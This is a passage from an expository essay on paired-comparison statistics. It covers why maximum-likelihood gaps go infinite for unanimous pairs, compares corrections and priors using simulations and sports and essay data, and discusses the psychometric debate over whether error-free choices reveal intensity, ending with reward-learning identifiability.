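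*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) drops the usual assumption that winning probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and allows any pattern of comparisons. Its analysis rests on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an estimate. If one item beats another with probability p, each comparison contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the difference between their logit scores. That is .25 for an evenly matched pair and .0099 for a pair at .99, so about 25 comparisons of the lopsided pair provide as much information as one of the even pair. At .999 it takes about 250. Whether a finite estimate exists, and how accurate it is, therefore depends on where in the network the informative comparisons lie as well as on their number.

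### Allowing "equal" as an answer

Some experiments let people say that two options are equal. The model then needs a threshold: the chooser answers "equal" whenever the momentary difference is smaller than some distance d, which the analyst estimates along with the scale values. Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models*, proved the first condition for such models that is both necessary and sufficient. It has three parts:

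- At least one answer is "equal". Otherwise the best estimate of d is zero, which the model excludes.
- For every division of the options into two groups, there is either an "equal" answer between the groups or a win in each direction.
- Some closed loop of answers contains more wins than "equal" answers. The loop must follow each win from winner to loser but may cross an "equal" answer either way.

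The loop prevents the threshold d and the gaps from growing together without limit. When d is very large, a win stays probable only if the winner is at least about d above the loser, and an "equal" answer stays probable only if the two options are within about d of each other. Around the loop, each win therefore lowers the value by at least about d, and each "equal" answer raises it by at most about d. With more wins than "equal" answers, the value could not return to where it started.

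With only two options, an "equal" answer therefore cannot replace an upset. Suppose 20 people prefer A to B, 10 call them equal and nobody prefers B. The only loop from A to B and back contains one win and one "equal" answer, so there is no finite estimate. An "equal" answer can be enough when there are three options. If A beats B, B beats C, and someone calls A and C equal, the loop contains two wins and one "equal" answer. These three answers give finite estimates for both the gaps and the threshold, although nobody chose C over B or B over A.

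## 1935 to the present: corrections and priors that give a finite answer

When maximum likelihood gives no finite gap, the analyst can get a finite estimate by adding a fraction of an answer to the data, penalizing large gaps, or using a prior, which assigns a probability to each gap before anyone makes a comparison. If there is no other evidence about the pair, the size of the estimate depends heavily on which method the analyst chooses.

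### Doses with no survivors

Biologists met the same difficulty when they tested poisons. They gave each batch of insects a different dose and converted the proportion killed to a probit. The probits often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. A dose that kills the whole batch has an infinite probit, so it can't be plotted.

Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, worked through an example with flour beetles and carbon disulphide gas. No beetle survived the highest concentration. Bliss drew a provisional straight line by eye, which predicted a probit of 2.61 at that concentration, and he used 2.95 in place of infinity. (His printed figures are 5 higher, a convention that avoided negative numbers.) The replacement agrees with the formula

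corrected probit = z + (1 − Φ(z)) / φ(z)

where z is the predicted probit. The corrected value lies above the line because slightly more beetles died than the line predicted. Bliss then calculated the final line from the weighted probits. A batch of 29 beetles with no survivors got a weight of 1.2, against 17.1 for a batch of 27 in which about half died. Fisher (1935), in *The Case of Zero Survivors in Probit Assays*, dealt with such batches in a two-page note. If the analyst corrects every dose in the same way and repeats the calculation until the line stops moving, the result is the maximum likelihood line.

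Bliss also warned against counting such batches as full evidence that the line fits. Where the line predicts almost no survivors, the observed result can hardly differ from the prediction. Hevner's check of her handwriting scale had the same weakness for specimens far apart on the scale.

The method works because the experimenter knows the doses, so a line fitted to the other batches predicts the missing value. In a paired-comparison experiment, the experimenter can likewise predict a missing value from other pairs, but not if the pair is isolated.

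### Adding part of an answer

A simpler rule, usually credited to the statistician Joseph Berkson, does not require a fitted line. It replaces a proportion of 0 in n trials with 1/(2n) and a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n), which changes the count by one half. *On the Bias of Various Estimators of the Logit and Its Variance* (1967) lists Berkson's 1953 proposal among several modified logits, along with others by J. B. S. Haldane and Francis Anscombe. Haldane and Anscombe added one half to both the success and failure counts, whether or not either was zero.

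Psychologists needed the same kind of correction in signal detection experiments, which measure how well people notice a faint signal. The measure d′ is the probit of the hit rate minus the probit of the false-alarm rate, and it is infinite for anyone who detects every signal. Suppose a person detects 20 signals out of 20 and raises 2 false alarms in 20 trials without a signal. Berkson's rule gives a d′ of 3.24. Adding half to all four counts gives 3.16, because it also changes the false-alarm rate. In 1995 Michael Hautus compared the two corrections by simulation and found the second less biased.

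For paired comparisons, Tsukida and Gupta describe a "0/1 fix" that changes only the unanimous counts. Their text gives the replacement proportions as 1/n and 1 − 1/n, but their formula moves half a count, which makes them 1/(2n) and 1 − 1/(2n). For 30 to 0 the difference is considerable: 3.37 logits by the text and 4.08 by the formula. They also describe adding a constant to both counts, and recommend one half, while noting that no value is best in general. If a is the constant, the gap becomes

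gap = ln( (wins + a) / (losses + a) )

One half does have a mathematical argument behind it. With n comparisons and a true probability p, the average error of this estimate is approximately

(a − ½)(1 − 2p) / ( n·p(1 − p) )

which is zero when a is one half. MRC CBU's *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a statistics guide from a Cambridge research unit, cites a similar result for the logarithm of an odds ratio.

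However, the approximation assumes that both outcomes occur reasonably often, and the correction is badly biased when one is very rare. If choosers prefer an option nine times in ten, thirty comparisons are seldom unanimous, and the half-count estimate averages 2.20 logits, which matches the true gap. If they prefer it 999 times in 1,000, the comparisons are nearly always unanimous, and the estimate averages 4.08 logits when the true gap is 6.91.

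Adding one count to each side is equivalent to assuming beforehand that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable, then using the average value of p after the data. After w wins and l losses, that average is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). For 30 to 0 it is 31/32, which gives a gap of 3.43 logits. But Tsukida and Gupta point out that the most probable value of p under this prior is still the observed proportion, which here is 1 and gives an infinite gap. Averaging the gap itself, rather than converting the average p to a gap, gives 3.99 logits. The estimate therefore depends on which summary the analyst uses, even with the same prior and data.

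### Firth's penalty

In 1993 David Firth proposed a general method for reducing the bias of maximum likelihood estimates. Instead of log L, the analyst maximizes

log L + ½ ln |I|

where |I| is the determinant of the Fisher information. The information about a gap shrinks towards zero as the predicted proportion approaches 1, so the added term falls without limit and stops the estimate from going to infinity.

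For a single pair, the information is n·p(1 − p). Firth's penalty is half the logarithm of this, which is ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p) plus a constant. Adding half a win to each side adds the same two terms to log L, so for a single pair Firth's penalty is equivalent to the half-count rule.

With more options, the two methods differ. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain that Firth's penalty adds h/2 wins to each side of a pair, where h is the pair's leverage. Leverage measures how much the pair's fitted gap depends on its own comparisons. If the comparisons link all the options, the leverages add up to one less than the number of options. The penalty therefore adds only two comparisons in total to the three-option experiment. The unanimous pair gets 0.16 wins on each side, and the other two pairs get 0.39 and 0.45.

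The penalty corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that statisticians call non-informative. Meyvisch (2016), in *Evaluation of the Addition of Firth's Penalty Term to the Bradley-Terry Likelihood*, counts this as an advantage because the analyst doesn't have to alter the data arbitrarily. The penalty has been an option in software since at least Firth's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2005).

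### Normal priors

An analyst can also state directly which gaps are plausible. A normal prior centred on zero, with variance v, subtracts gap²/(2v) from the log-likelihood. For n wins in n comparisons, the estimate is the gap g at which the pull of the data balances the pull of the prior:

n·(1 − σ(g)) = g / v

With thirty wins, the solution is 2.43 logits if v is 1 and 6.18 if v is 100. In regression, this penalty is called ridge.

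In most software the prior applies to each option's scale value, so the gap between two options has twice the prior variance of either value. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, use such priors because they give estimates even when maximum likelihood does not. They explain that a prior with a small spread implies options of similar strength, while one with a large spread lets the program search among probabilities close to 0 and 1.

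A wide prior on the gap implies a strong assumption about proportions, even though it can look cautious. If the gap has a variance of 100, choosers are expected to agree at least 99 per cent of the time on about 65 per cent of pairs. That share is 2 per cent under a prior that is uniform in p and 13 per cent under Jeffreys's prior. If the gap has a variance of 1, fewer than one pair in 100,000 is expected to reach that level of agreement.

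A flat prior on the gap still requires choosing a range. Tsukida and Gupta consider a flat prior between −t and t and take the posterior mean as the estimate. Thirty unanimous answers rule out small gaps but not large ones, so the estimate depends mainly on t. Under the logistic model, it is about 6.8 logits if t is 10 and 11.9 if t is 20.

### Invented opponents

Sports statisticians often prefer to add invented games, giving every team the same number of wins and losses against a dummy opponent of average strength. Each team then has at least part of a win and part of a loss, and the dummy links all the teams, so a finite estimate always exists. The added wins and losses needn't be whole numbers. Hamilton and Tawn report that early rankings of American college hockey teams seem to have used half a win and half a loss for each team.

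The dummy pulls every team towards the average, including those with ordinary records. If each team gets one win and one loss against the dummy, an isolated pair at 30 to 0 comes out 3.69 logits apart. With half a win and half a loss, the gap is 4.31 logits.

Schools use yet another adjustment when teachers grade essays by comparing them. The platform No More Marking fits its scales with a program that by default adds

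0.3 · (1 − 2·wins / comparisons)

to each essay's wins. An essay that has won all its comparisons loses 0.3 of a win, one that has lost them all gains 0.3, and one with an even record stays the same. Hamilton and Tawn call this apparently the predominant penalty in such assessments, though they complain that published studies often don't say whether they used any.

### Thirty answers, seven gaps

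The table applies these rules to one isolated pair that went 30 to 0.

| Rule | Gap in logits | Implied proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Change the counts to 29.5 and 0.5 | 4.08 | .983 |
| Add half a count to each side (also Firth's penalty) | 4.11 | .984 |
| Add one count to each side | 3.43 | .969 |
| Move 0.3 of a count from winner to loser | 4.60 | .990 |
| One win and one loss each against a dummy | 3.69 | .976 |
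| Normal prior on the gap, variance 1 | 2.43 | .919 |
| Normal prior on the gap, variance 100 | 6.18 | .998 |

The implied odds range from about 11 to 1 up to 480 to 1. All seven gaps exceed 2.25 logits, the 95 per cent lower bound for thirty unanimous answers, so the data give little reason to reject any of them.

Now keep the half-count rule fixed and change only the number of judges:

| Unanimous answers | Lower bound in logits | Half-count gap in logits |
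|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 3.04 |
| 30 | 2.25 | 4.11 |
| 100 | 3.49 | 5.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.81 | 7.60 |

If the two photographs are the same in every row, the reported gap is still two and a half times as large with 1,000 judges as with 10. Part of this increase is justified because the lower bound also rises. With n unanimous answers, the bound corresponds to a dissent rate of about 3 in n, while the half-count estimate assumes about half a dissent in n. For large n, the estimated odds are therefore about six times the odds at the lower bound, or about three times if one count is added to each side instead of half. This factor comes from the correction rule rather than from the judges' answers, which determine the bound.

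This matters most when an experimenter compares some pairs more often than others. If ten judges all prefer A to B and a hundred all prefer C to D, the half-count rule puts C and D 2.3 logits further apart than A and B, though the true gap between A and B could be just as large or larger.

Assigning a fixed gap to unanimous results avoids this growth. The International Chess Federation's rating tables treat a perfect score as a difference of 800 points, however many games the player won. On the usual logistic version of the chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, that is 4.61 logits. Label smoothing, a technique from neural-network training, replaces a target of 1 with a fixed number slightly below it. Both methods give the same gap for three wins as for three hundred, even though three hundred wins are stronger evidence of a large gap.

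### A pair with neighbours

The choice of rule matters much less when other comparisons also provide information about the gap. The last column below shows the results of fitting all three pairs of the three-option experiment together.

| Method | 30 to 0 alone | 30 to 0 within the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 3.79 |
| Firth's penalty | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Half a count added to every count | 4.11 | 3.44 |
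| Normal prior on each scale value, variance 1 | 2.96 | 3.17 |

With the neighbours included, the four estimates span 0.62 logits, slightly less than one standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate. The sixty comparisons involving option 2 provide most of the constraint on the estimate that the prior had to provide for the isolated pair. An experimenter who can still collect data will usually gain more from adding an intermediate option than from choosing a better correction.

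### Simulated judges

Simulations can show which method is most accurate, because the researcher sets the true values. Tsukida and Gupta first simulated 25 people judging two options, with 10,000 runs at various true gaps. With a true gap of 2 probits, all 25 people agree in about 56 per cent of runs, which makes the uncorrected estimate infinite. Adding one to each option's count did better than no correction at every gap they tried. The average gap under a flat prior did better still when the options were far apart, but could do worse when they were close.

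Tsukida and Gupta then simulated ten options, again with 25 judges for each pair, and averaged over 1,000 runs. Least squares became less accurate as the options spread out, whether it used the 0/1 fix or left out the unanimous pairs. Maximum likelihood was less affected. For options at least one standard deviation apart, they recommend adding a standard normal prior on each scale value.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments on a harder case, with six options spaced 2 units apart, so that about 91 per cent of observers would prefer each option to the one below it. Plain maximum likelihood stretched the scale on average, and leaving out unanimous pairs shrank it. They report that limiting every distance to a range such as −3 to 3, another common practice, also introduces a bias.

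Their own remedy is a prior built from the experiment's data. For each pair, they compute the likelihood of every possible distance, then average the resulting curves over all the pairs. A unanimous pair has no usable curve, so they first change its count to the nearest non-unanimous count, such as 29 to 1. Multiplying each pair's likelihood by the average curve makes untypical distances less likely, and a small constant added to the curve keeps them possible. This prior reduced the bias, and in a further 10,000 simulated experiments it improved accuracy most when there were few observers. However, it still contains a count correction and assumes that the other pairs are a fair guide to the unanimous one.

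In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's test, the standard normal prior that Tsukida and Gupta recommend made the confidence intervals much narrower but increased the error, which shows that a prior can produce a narrow interval in the wrong place. Differences in how the true values were chosen may explain some of the disagreement. Tsukida and Gupta drew theirs from a range centred on zero, as the prior is, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk fixed the lowest option at zero and placed the others 1 to 4 units above it.

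*Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) proposed a ridge penalty whose strength the analyst tunes to the data. In its simulations, a standard bias-reducing penalty was appreciably more accurate than maximum likelihood, and the tuned ridge penalty was more accurate than both. Tuning can't help with an isolated pair, because the analyst needs the spread of many other items to choose a suitable strength.

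### Basketball and table tennis

Real data have no known true values, but an analyst can wait for more results. John Linacre did so with college basketball in *Paired Comparison*. By 30 November 1998, 87 teams had played 124 games among themselves, fewer than three per team. For 52 teams the results gave finite estimates, but the other 35 had only won or only lost against those 52. By 22 December the total was 203 games and every team had at least one win and one loss. Linacre applied four corrections to the November results and compared the estimates with the uncorrected ones from December:

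| Correction to the November results | Correlation with December | Spread of the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust unbeaten and winless teams by 0.3 of a game | .59 | much too wide |
| Adjust them by 0.5 of a game | .56 | still too wide |
| Win and loss against an average dummy, at half weight | .67 | too narrow |
| Loss to a very strong dummy and win over a very weak one | .71 | slightly too wide |

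The very strong dummy was placed 5 logits above the average and the very weak one 5 logits below. Almost any team would lose to the strong one and beat the weak one, so these results hardly affect the ratings of teams near the middle, but they pull the ratings of teams at the ends toward the average.

Linacre noticed that the adjustment always puts an unbeaten team about 1 logit above a team with a similar schedule and one loss, even after a hundred games, when one would expect the two to be almost equal.

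The comparison favours dummies over adjusting only the extreme teams, but it is weak evidence about which kind of dummy is best. The December estimates include the November games, so the two sets are not independent. Linacre also chose the distance of 5 logits after pilot work with football data. With 87 teams, a correlation of about .7 has a standard error of roughly .06, which is larger than the difference between .67 and .71. Correlation also does not depend on the width of the scale, which extreme proportions distort most.

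Meyvisch applied Firth's penalty to a season's results for 770 table tennis players in Belgium, half of whom had played at least 61 matches. About 5 per cent of the players failed to meet the condition for a finite estimate. Dropping them might have left others with no finite estimate, so Meyvisch gave every player an invented win and an invented loss against an opponent of equal strength. Meyvisch then compared the results with and without the penalty. The penalty pulled the ratings slightly towards the centre, most of all for players with fewer than 30 matches and for those who had won at most 20 per cent or at least about 80 per cent of their matches.

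Meyvisch acknowledges that the invented games had already produced part of the penalty's effect, so the study probably understates that effect. It also doesn't show that the penalized ratings were better at predicting later matches.

### Close matches can stretch the scale

Many assessments use earlier results to choose each new pair, because closely matched options give more information per comparison. Hamilton and Tawn show that choosing pairs this way makes the choice of penalty much more important. They simulated assessments of 100 items, each compared 20 times, and ran 1,000 assessments for each combination of pairing scheme and three distributions of true quality. All four penalties they tested kept the error small with random pairs, but exaggerated the differences at the extremes with a Swiss tournament, which pairs items with similar records so far.

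Hamilton and Tawn explain the problem using the example of two strong items of nearly equal quality. One must win when they are compared, and its estimate then becomes very high because it has beaten a strong opponent. Enough repeat comparisons would correct this, but most assessments have too few. The penalty that worked best adds the same small number of wins in each direction to every possible pair, so it draws together the estimates even of items that were never compared.

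Hamilton and Tawn found the same effect in examiners' comparisons of 150 school English essays. One study had chosen the pairs adaptively and another at random, with 13 or 14 judgements per essay in each. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated essay qualities, in logits:

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
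| Firth's | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy, a quarter of a win and loss | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 of a win and loss, spread over all pairs | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 of a win and loss, spread over all pairs | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With adaptive pairs, the estimated spread of the same essays varies by a factor of three. With all the data (about 31 judgements per essay), the penalized estimates agree to within 0.21 logits. A penalty of 0.5 corrects the adaptive result but seems too strong for random pairs, so no single penalty suits both.

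A stretched scale also looks more reliable than it is, because the usual reliability measure rises when the estimates are far apart relative to their errors. In the original analysis of these essays, reliability was higher for the adaptive study alone than for all the data together.

### When a prior is knowledge

A prior adds information if it is based on evidence about the options being compared. Bliss's line came from other doses of the same gas, and a tuned ridge penalty uses the spread of the other teams in the league. An examiner might use the spread of last year's essays, but should check that it still applies. Hamilton and Tawn set the spread in their simulations to 2 logits because an earlier study had found about that much, but the real essays they analysed had a spread of between 1.2 and 1.5.

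Other priors are chosen only to make the estimates finite. A variance of 100 implies that choosers are nearly unanimous about two-thirds of all pairs, but analysts don't choose it because they believe that, and the default of 0.3 is the same for every kind of item. Such a setting is harmless if the analyst needs only the order of the options and other settings give the same order. It is also harmless if divided pairs almost completely determine the gap, as in the combined essay data. It becomes a problem when someone treats the size of a unanimous pair's gap as a measurement.

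Analysts should therefore state which correction they used, report the raw counts of unanimous pairs, and repeat the fit with at least one much weaker and one much stronger correction. If the gap changes by several logits, as it does for the isolated pair, they should report only a lower bound. For results close to unanimous, Meyvisch recommends intervals based on the shape of the likelihood, because the usual symmetric intervals fit badly there.

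*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* describes support intervals, which need no prior. A support interval contains every value that makes the data at least 1/k as probable as the best value does, with k typically 8 or 32. For thirty wins in thirty, the interval with k = 8 begins at 2.63 logits and has no upper limit.

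## Since the 1950s: why a perfectly consistent chooser reveals order but not intensity

Corrections and priors help when a sample is too small to contain a dissenting answer, but a chooser who never makes mistakes won't give one however large the sample is. The answers then show which option the chooser values more, but not how much more. Psychologists have argued over this since the 1950s because it implies that the distances on a Thurstone or Bradley–Terry scale come from people's mistakes.

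### Two people with the same preference

Suppose that Anna and Ben both value option A exactly 1 unit more than option B. Anna's judgments vary a lot from one occasion to the next, with a noise scale of 1. Ben's vary much less, with a noise scale of 0.1. Under the logistic model, their chances of picking A are

Anna: σ(1 / 1) = .731

Ben: σ(1 / 0.1) = σ(10) = .99995

Anna picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, while Ben picks A in all but about one of every 22,000 comparisons. An analyst who assumes that both have a noise scale of 1 will infer a gap between A and B of 1 for Anna and 10 for Ben. Ben then seems to care ten times as much about the difference, when in fact he cares as much as Anna does and his noise scale is a tenth of hers.

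Asking Ben the same question 22,000 times is impractical, and in thirty comparisons he will almost certainly pick A every time. Maximum likelihood would then estimate his gap as infinite, and the half-count rule would estimate it as 4.11 logits. The half-count estimate would very probably be the same if his true gap were 0.6 units or 60.

### What the choices determine

Both halves of the problem follow from the basic formula, P(a over b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / s ). If the noise scale s is above zero, the analyst can invert F:

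F⁻¹( P(a over b) ) = ( u(a) − u(b) ) / s

The choices determine only the right-hand side. Choices alone can't fix the noise scale s, so no number of them can show whether Ben's gaps are larger than Anna's. One person's gaps can be compared with each other if s is the same for every pair, because s cancels when the analyst divides one gap by another. Anna's answers can therefore show that her gap between A and B is twice her gap between B and C, provided that the analyst has the right curve.

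As s shrinks to zero, the size of the gap divided by s grows without limit, so P goes to 1 if a is worth more than b and to 0 if a is worth less. A chooser with no noise therefore picks a exactly when u(a) > u(b). Replacing every value u with g(u), where g is any strictly increasing function, leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because g(u(a)) > g(u(b)) exactly when u(a) > u(b). Conversely, two sets of values that predict the same choices must put the options in the same order, so some increasing function turns one set into the other.

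For example, the values 0, 1 and 2 for three options predict the same error-free choices as 0, 1 and 1,000, or 0, 999 and 1,000. Error-free choices therefore don't reveal even the ratio between the two gaps, which Anna's noisy answers would have revealed.

In principle this happens only when s is exactly zero, but in practice the loss is gradual. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gap after 100 comparisons, calculated from the Fisher information for a true gap of 1 and a known noise scale.

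| Noise scale | Better option chosen | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 0.42 | 92% | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.48 |

The estimate is most precise when the noise scale is about 0.42 times the gap. More noise obscures the difference, and less noise makes errors too rare for their rate to be estimated well. The last row is only a rough guide, since 100 comparisons would nearly always be unanimous. The precision also depends on knowing the noise scale. Someone who chooses the better option 92 per cent of the time could have a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 0.42, or a gap of 10 and a noise scale of 4.2.

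A mistake reveals the size of the gap only if it becomes rarer as the gap grows. Suppose that once in 500 comparisons Ben stops paying attention and presses a button at random. He then picks B about once in 1,000 comparisons, so his answers imply a gap of about 6.9 logits whether his real gap is 10 times his noise scale or 100 times.

### When a whole group agrees

In most paired-comparison studies, researchers ask many people once each instead of asking one person many times. Thurstone's Case II covers this design, which he used in his study of crimes. The variation then comes mainly from differences between people, which changes the meaning of a unanimous result.

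Suppose that nobody in a group makes mistakes, and that their personal gaps vary normally around an average m with a spread of τ. The share who prefer A is Φ(m/τ), so the estimated gap is m/τ probits. In one group everyone prefers A slightly, with an average gap of 0.1 and a spread of 0.02. The estimate is 5 probits, and any real study would find the group unanimous. In another group the average gap and the spread are both 10. About 84 per cent prefer A, which gives an estimate of 1 probit. The first group's estimate is five times the second's, although its average gap is only a hundredth as large.

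A less artificial case is Trynes's study of crimes, in which all 77 respondents put murder above both manslaughter and theft. Presumably most of them saw a much bigger difference between murder and theft than between murder and manslaughter, but both comparisons came out 77 to 0.

### Guttman, Loevinger and Luce

In 1944, Louis Guttman described a scale with no errors. On a test of ability that fits this scale, a person answers a question correctly exactly when their ability is at least equal to its difficulty. A score of 2 then means that the person answered the two easiest questions correctly and failed all the others. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) states the result proved above, that any change to the abilities and difficulties that preserves their order leaves the predicted answers the same. It also points out that Guttman offered the scale as a way to sort and score data, and that later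 writers turned it into a model of how people answer.

Ten years later the psychologist Jane Loevinger described a related difficulty in *The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory*. Test theorists had assumed that a more reliable test is a better measure, since random error weakens ("attenuates") the correlation between test scores and whatever the test measures. Loevinger showed that this fails beyond a certain point. If all the questions are equally difficult and nobody makes random errors, each person gets either everything right or everything wrong. The test is perfectly reliable but only sorts people into two groups.

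We can calculate the size of the effect for a test of twenty equally difficult questions. The test-takers' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and half of them pass each question.

| Noise scale | Correlation between score and ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | .80 |
| 0.5 | .91 |
| 1 | .93 |
| 2 | .86 |

Making the twenty questions range from easy to hard would solve Loevinger's problem, because error-free answers would then sort people into up to 21 ordered groups instead of two. But even these answers wouldn't show how far apart the groups are, so her paradox is milder than the one about intensity.

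Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) derived the Bradley–Terry formula from an axiom about choice and treated perfect discrimination separately. Roughly, the axiom is that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. This doesn't work when people always choose one of the two, because the odds are then infinite, so Luce gave such pairs their own rule. If people never choose x over y, x can be removed from any set that also contains y without affecting choices among the rest. His numerical scale applies only to sets in which people sometimes choose either member of every pair. A scale that covers a wider range has to be linked through intermediate options, as Hevner's handwriting scale was.

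### Michell's paradox

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has been the most persistent critic of scales built on errors. His main complaint is that psychologists assume, without testing, that attributes such as ability are quantities, when they might have only an order. He extended this criticism to users of the Rasch model, a common method of scoring exams. The Rasch model is the Bradley–Terry model applied to a person and a question, with the chance of a correct answer given by σ(ability − difficulty). *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004) argues that all the quantitative information in such models comes from an assumption about how random errors vary. Without errors, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability was at least equal to the question's difficulty.

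Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, turned this into a paradox. In other sciences, better observations give more precise measurements. But if psychologists improved their testing conditions until no random error remained, a scale with distances would become a Guttman scale, which has only an order. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze, finds that they vanish when the haze clears, and concludes that the haze produced them. By analogy, he thinks that distances which disappear along with the errors need independent evidence, which he says psychologists have not looked for.

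The comparison is a good argument against treating a well-fitting scale as proof that the distances are real, but a less convincing argument that they aren't. A laboratory balance that only tips left or right also stops providing information about distances when it is free of noise, yet the difference between 101 grams and 100 grams is still 1 gram. Michell wants psychologists to test whether attitudes or abilities resemble weights in this respect.

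### The replies

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answered that researchers do test the Rasch model against data. Such a test covers the assumption of quantity along with the model's other assumptions, and no science can test a hypothesis on its own. Michell replied that when the model fails, psychologists discard the questions that fit badly or blame one of the other assumptions, instead of questioning the assumption of quantity. He added that the model can fit even when the attribute has only an order.

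*Measurement and Mind* supports that last point with a simulation of 2,000 data sets. The simulation started with error-free answers by 1,000 people to ten questions and replaced between 5 and 100 per cent of them with random answers. A standard test rejected the Rasch model in data with up to about 35 per cent random answers. When about 65 per cent or more of the answers were random, the model seemed to fit perfectly, although the test's reliability had dropped. *Measurement and Mind* concludes that a good fit gives no evidence about whether the attribute has distances.

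The simulation shows that a good fit is weak evidence. But its people and questions had numerical values drawn from a normal distribution, and the error-free answers used only the order of those values. It therefore can't show what happens when an attribute has no distances. The fit may also have improved because mostly random answers contain little structure for a test to detect. R. Wood showed in 1978 that even coin tosses fit the Rasch model. At the other extreme, Klaus Kubinger and Clemens Draxler found in 2007 that they could not fit the model to ideal Guttman data. Maximum likelihood again failed for perfectly ordered answers, because the estimates were not unique.

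Andrew Kyngdon objected to the Rasch model for a different reason. On the theory he was using, measurement assigns numbers to represent relations that people can observe between objects, such as one rod being longer than another. He argued that the Rasch model starts from probabilities, which are not observable objects or events. Replying in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten agreed that fitting the model does not automatically produce a measurement, but thought it could in principle. In their view, it depends on what one accepts as an observable relation, which philosophers have not settled.

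Klaas Sijtsma denied that there was a paradox. According to a summary in *Measurement Theory*, he also argued that taking Michell's and Kyngdon's demands seriously would halt psychological research, and that Borsboom's side mistook the structure of a statistical model for a theory of the attribute. Sijtsma and Stephen Humphry both emphasized the need for theories of attributes. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) maintained that the paradox is genuine and that both Sijtsma and Humphry had misunderstood what conjoint measurement could contribute.

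Conjoint measurement is a way of testing for distances without assuming a particular error curve. For paired comparisons, one such test needs four options. If P(a over b) is at least as high as P(c over d), and F is strictly increasing with the same noise for every pair, then

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

Moving u(b) and u(c) to the opposite sides gives

u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d)

so P(a over c) must be at least as high as P(b over d). Suppose that people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time and C over D 70 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time and B over D 75 per cent. With enough answers to rule out chance, these results would refute every scale with equal noise, whether normal, logistic or any other shape.

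This is an advance on checking the fit of one assumed curve, but the paradox remains. If a chooser makes no errors, every proportion is 0 or 1, and we can't tell from the proportions which gap is larger. Michell accepts this limitation and calls such tests second best, because they still rely on the structure of the errors for evidence of quantity. He would prefer a psychological theory that explains why one question requires, say, twice the ability of another. In 2011, Kyngdon tested conditions of this kind on reading data that fitted the Rasch model and found that they held only in some circumstances.

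### What the errors measure

The case for inferring distances from errors is strongest when the source of the errors is known. Engineers sometimes add random noise of known size to a signal, a technique called dither, so that a device with only two outputs can measure a difference. The same could be done with the balance. If an experimenter adds random disturbances with a spread of 1 gram, the balance tips towards a weight that is 1 gram heavier 84 per cent of the time, and towards one that is half a gram heavier 69 per cent of the time. The experimenter can work out the difference from these percentages because the size of the noise is known. A psychologist has to infer the noise from the same answers used to estimate the distances.

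In choice data, the errors supply both the unit and the evidence about relative distance. If they supplied only a unit, the paradox would be as harmless as the choice between metres and feet. That is true of the comparison between Anna and Ben, whose scales differ in their units. But changing from metres to feet preserves the ratio of two lengths, whereas the ratio of two gaps can't be recovered once the noise is removed.

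That evidence may still not concern intensity. Suppose that three photographs have values of 1, 2 and 3, with equal noise, and that people choose each photograph over the one just below it 75 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along the scale, so people choose the highest over the lowest 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the values are 1, 2 and 4 and that the noise grows in proportion to the value. Taking logarithms turns these values into equal steps with equal noise, so the predicted proportions are the same. The two gaps are equal in the first case, but the upper gap is twice the lower in the second. Both accounts fit the choices perfectly and pass the four-option test, and no number of further choices could distinguish them.

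Choice frequencies measure how easily people can tell two options apart by value. They measure intensity only if the noise is the same size everywhere on the scale of intensity, and the choices can't confirm that it is. *Measurement and Mind* borrows a similar example from medicine. Doctors can measure the sediment in a blood sample in millimetres, and more sediment means more severe disease, but they can't conclude that a drug which lowers it from 75 to 60 has done more good than one which lowers it from 65 to 55. To measure intensity for the photographs, an experimenter would need other evidence, such as response times or choices between gambles.

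### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Researchers in reward inference, who try to work out someone's goals from their behaviour, have reached similar results. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues asked which reward functions would remain possible even with unlimited data. A reward function gives a number to each step of a course of action, and the total is the return. When people compare courses of action with Bradley–Terry noise of a known size, their choices determine the difference between any two returns, by the inversion shown earlier, but without noise they determine only the order.

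Because returns are sums, though, an order over them can limit the relative values of individual steps, even when the chooser never errs. Suppose such a chooser prefers one jewel to three coins and four coins to one jewel, and each coin adds the same amount. The jewel must then be worth between three and four coins. The earlier proof that any increasing function fits the choices equally well depends on the options having no such parts in common.

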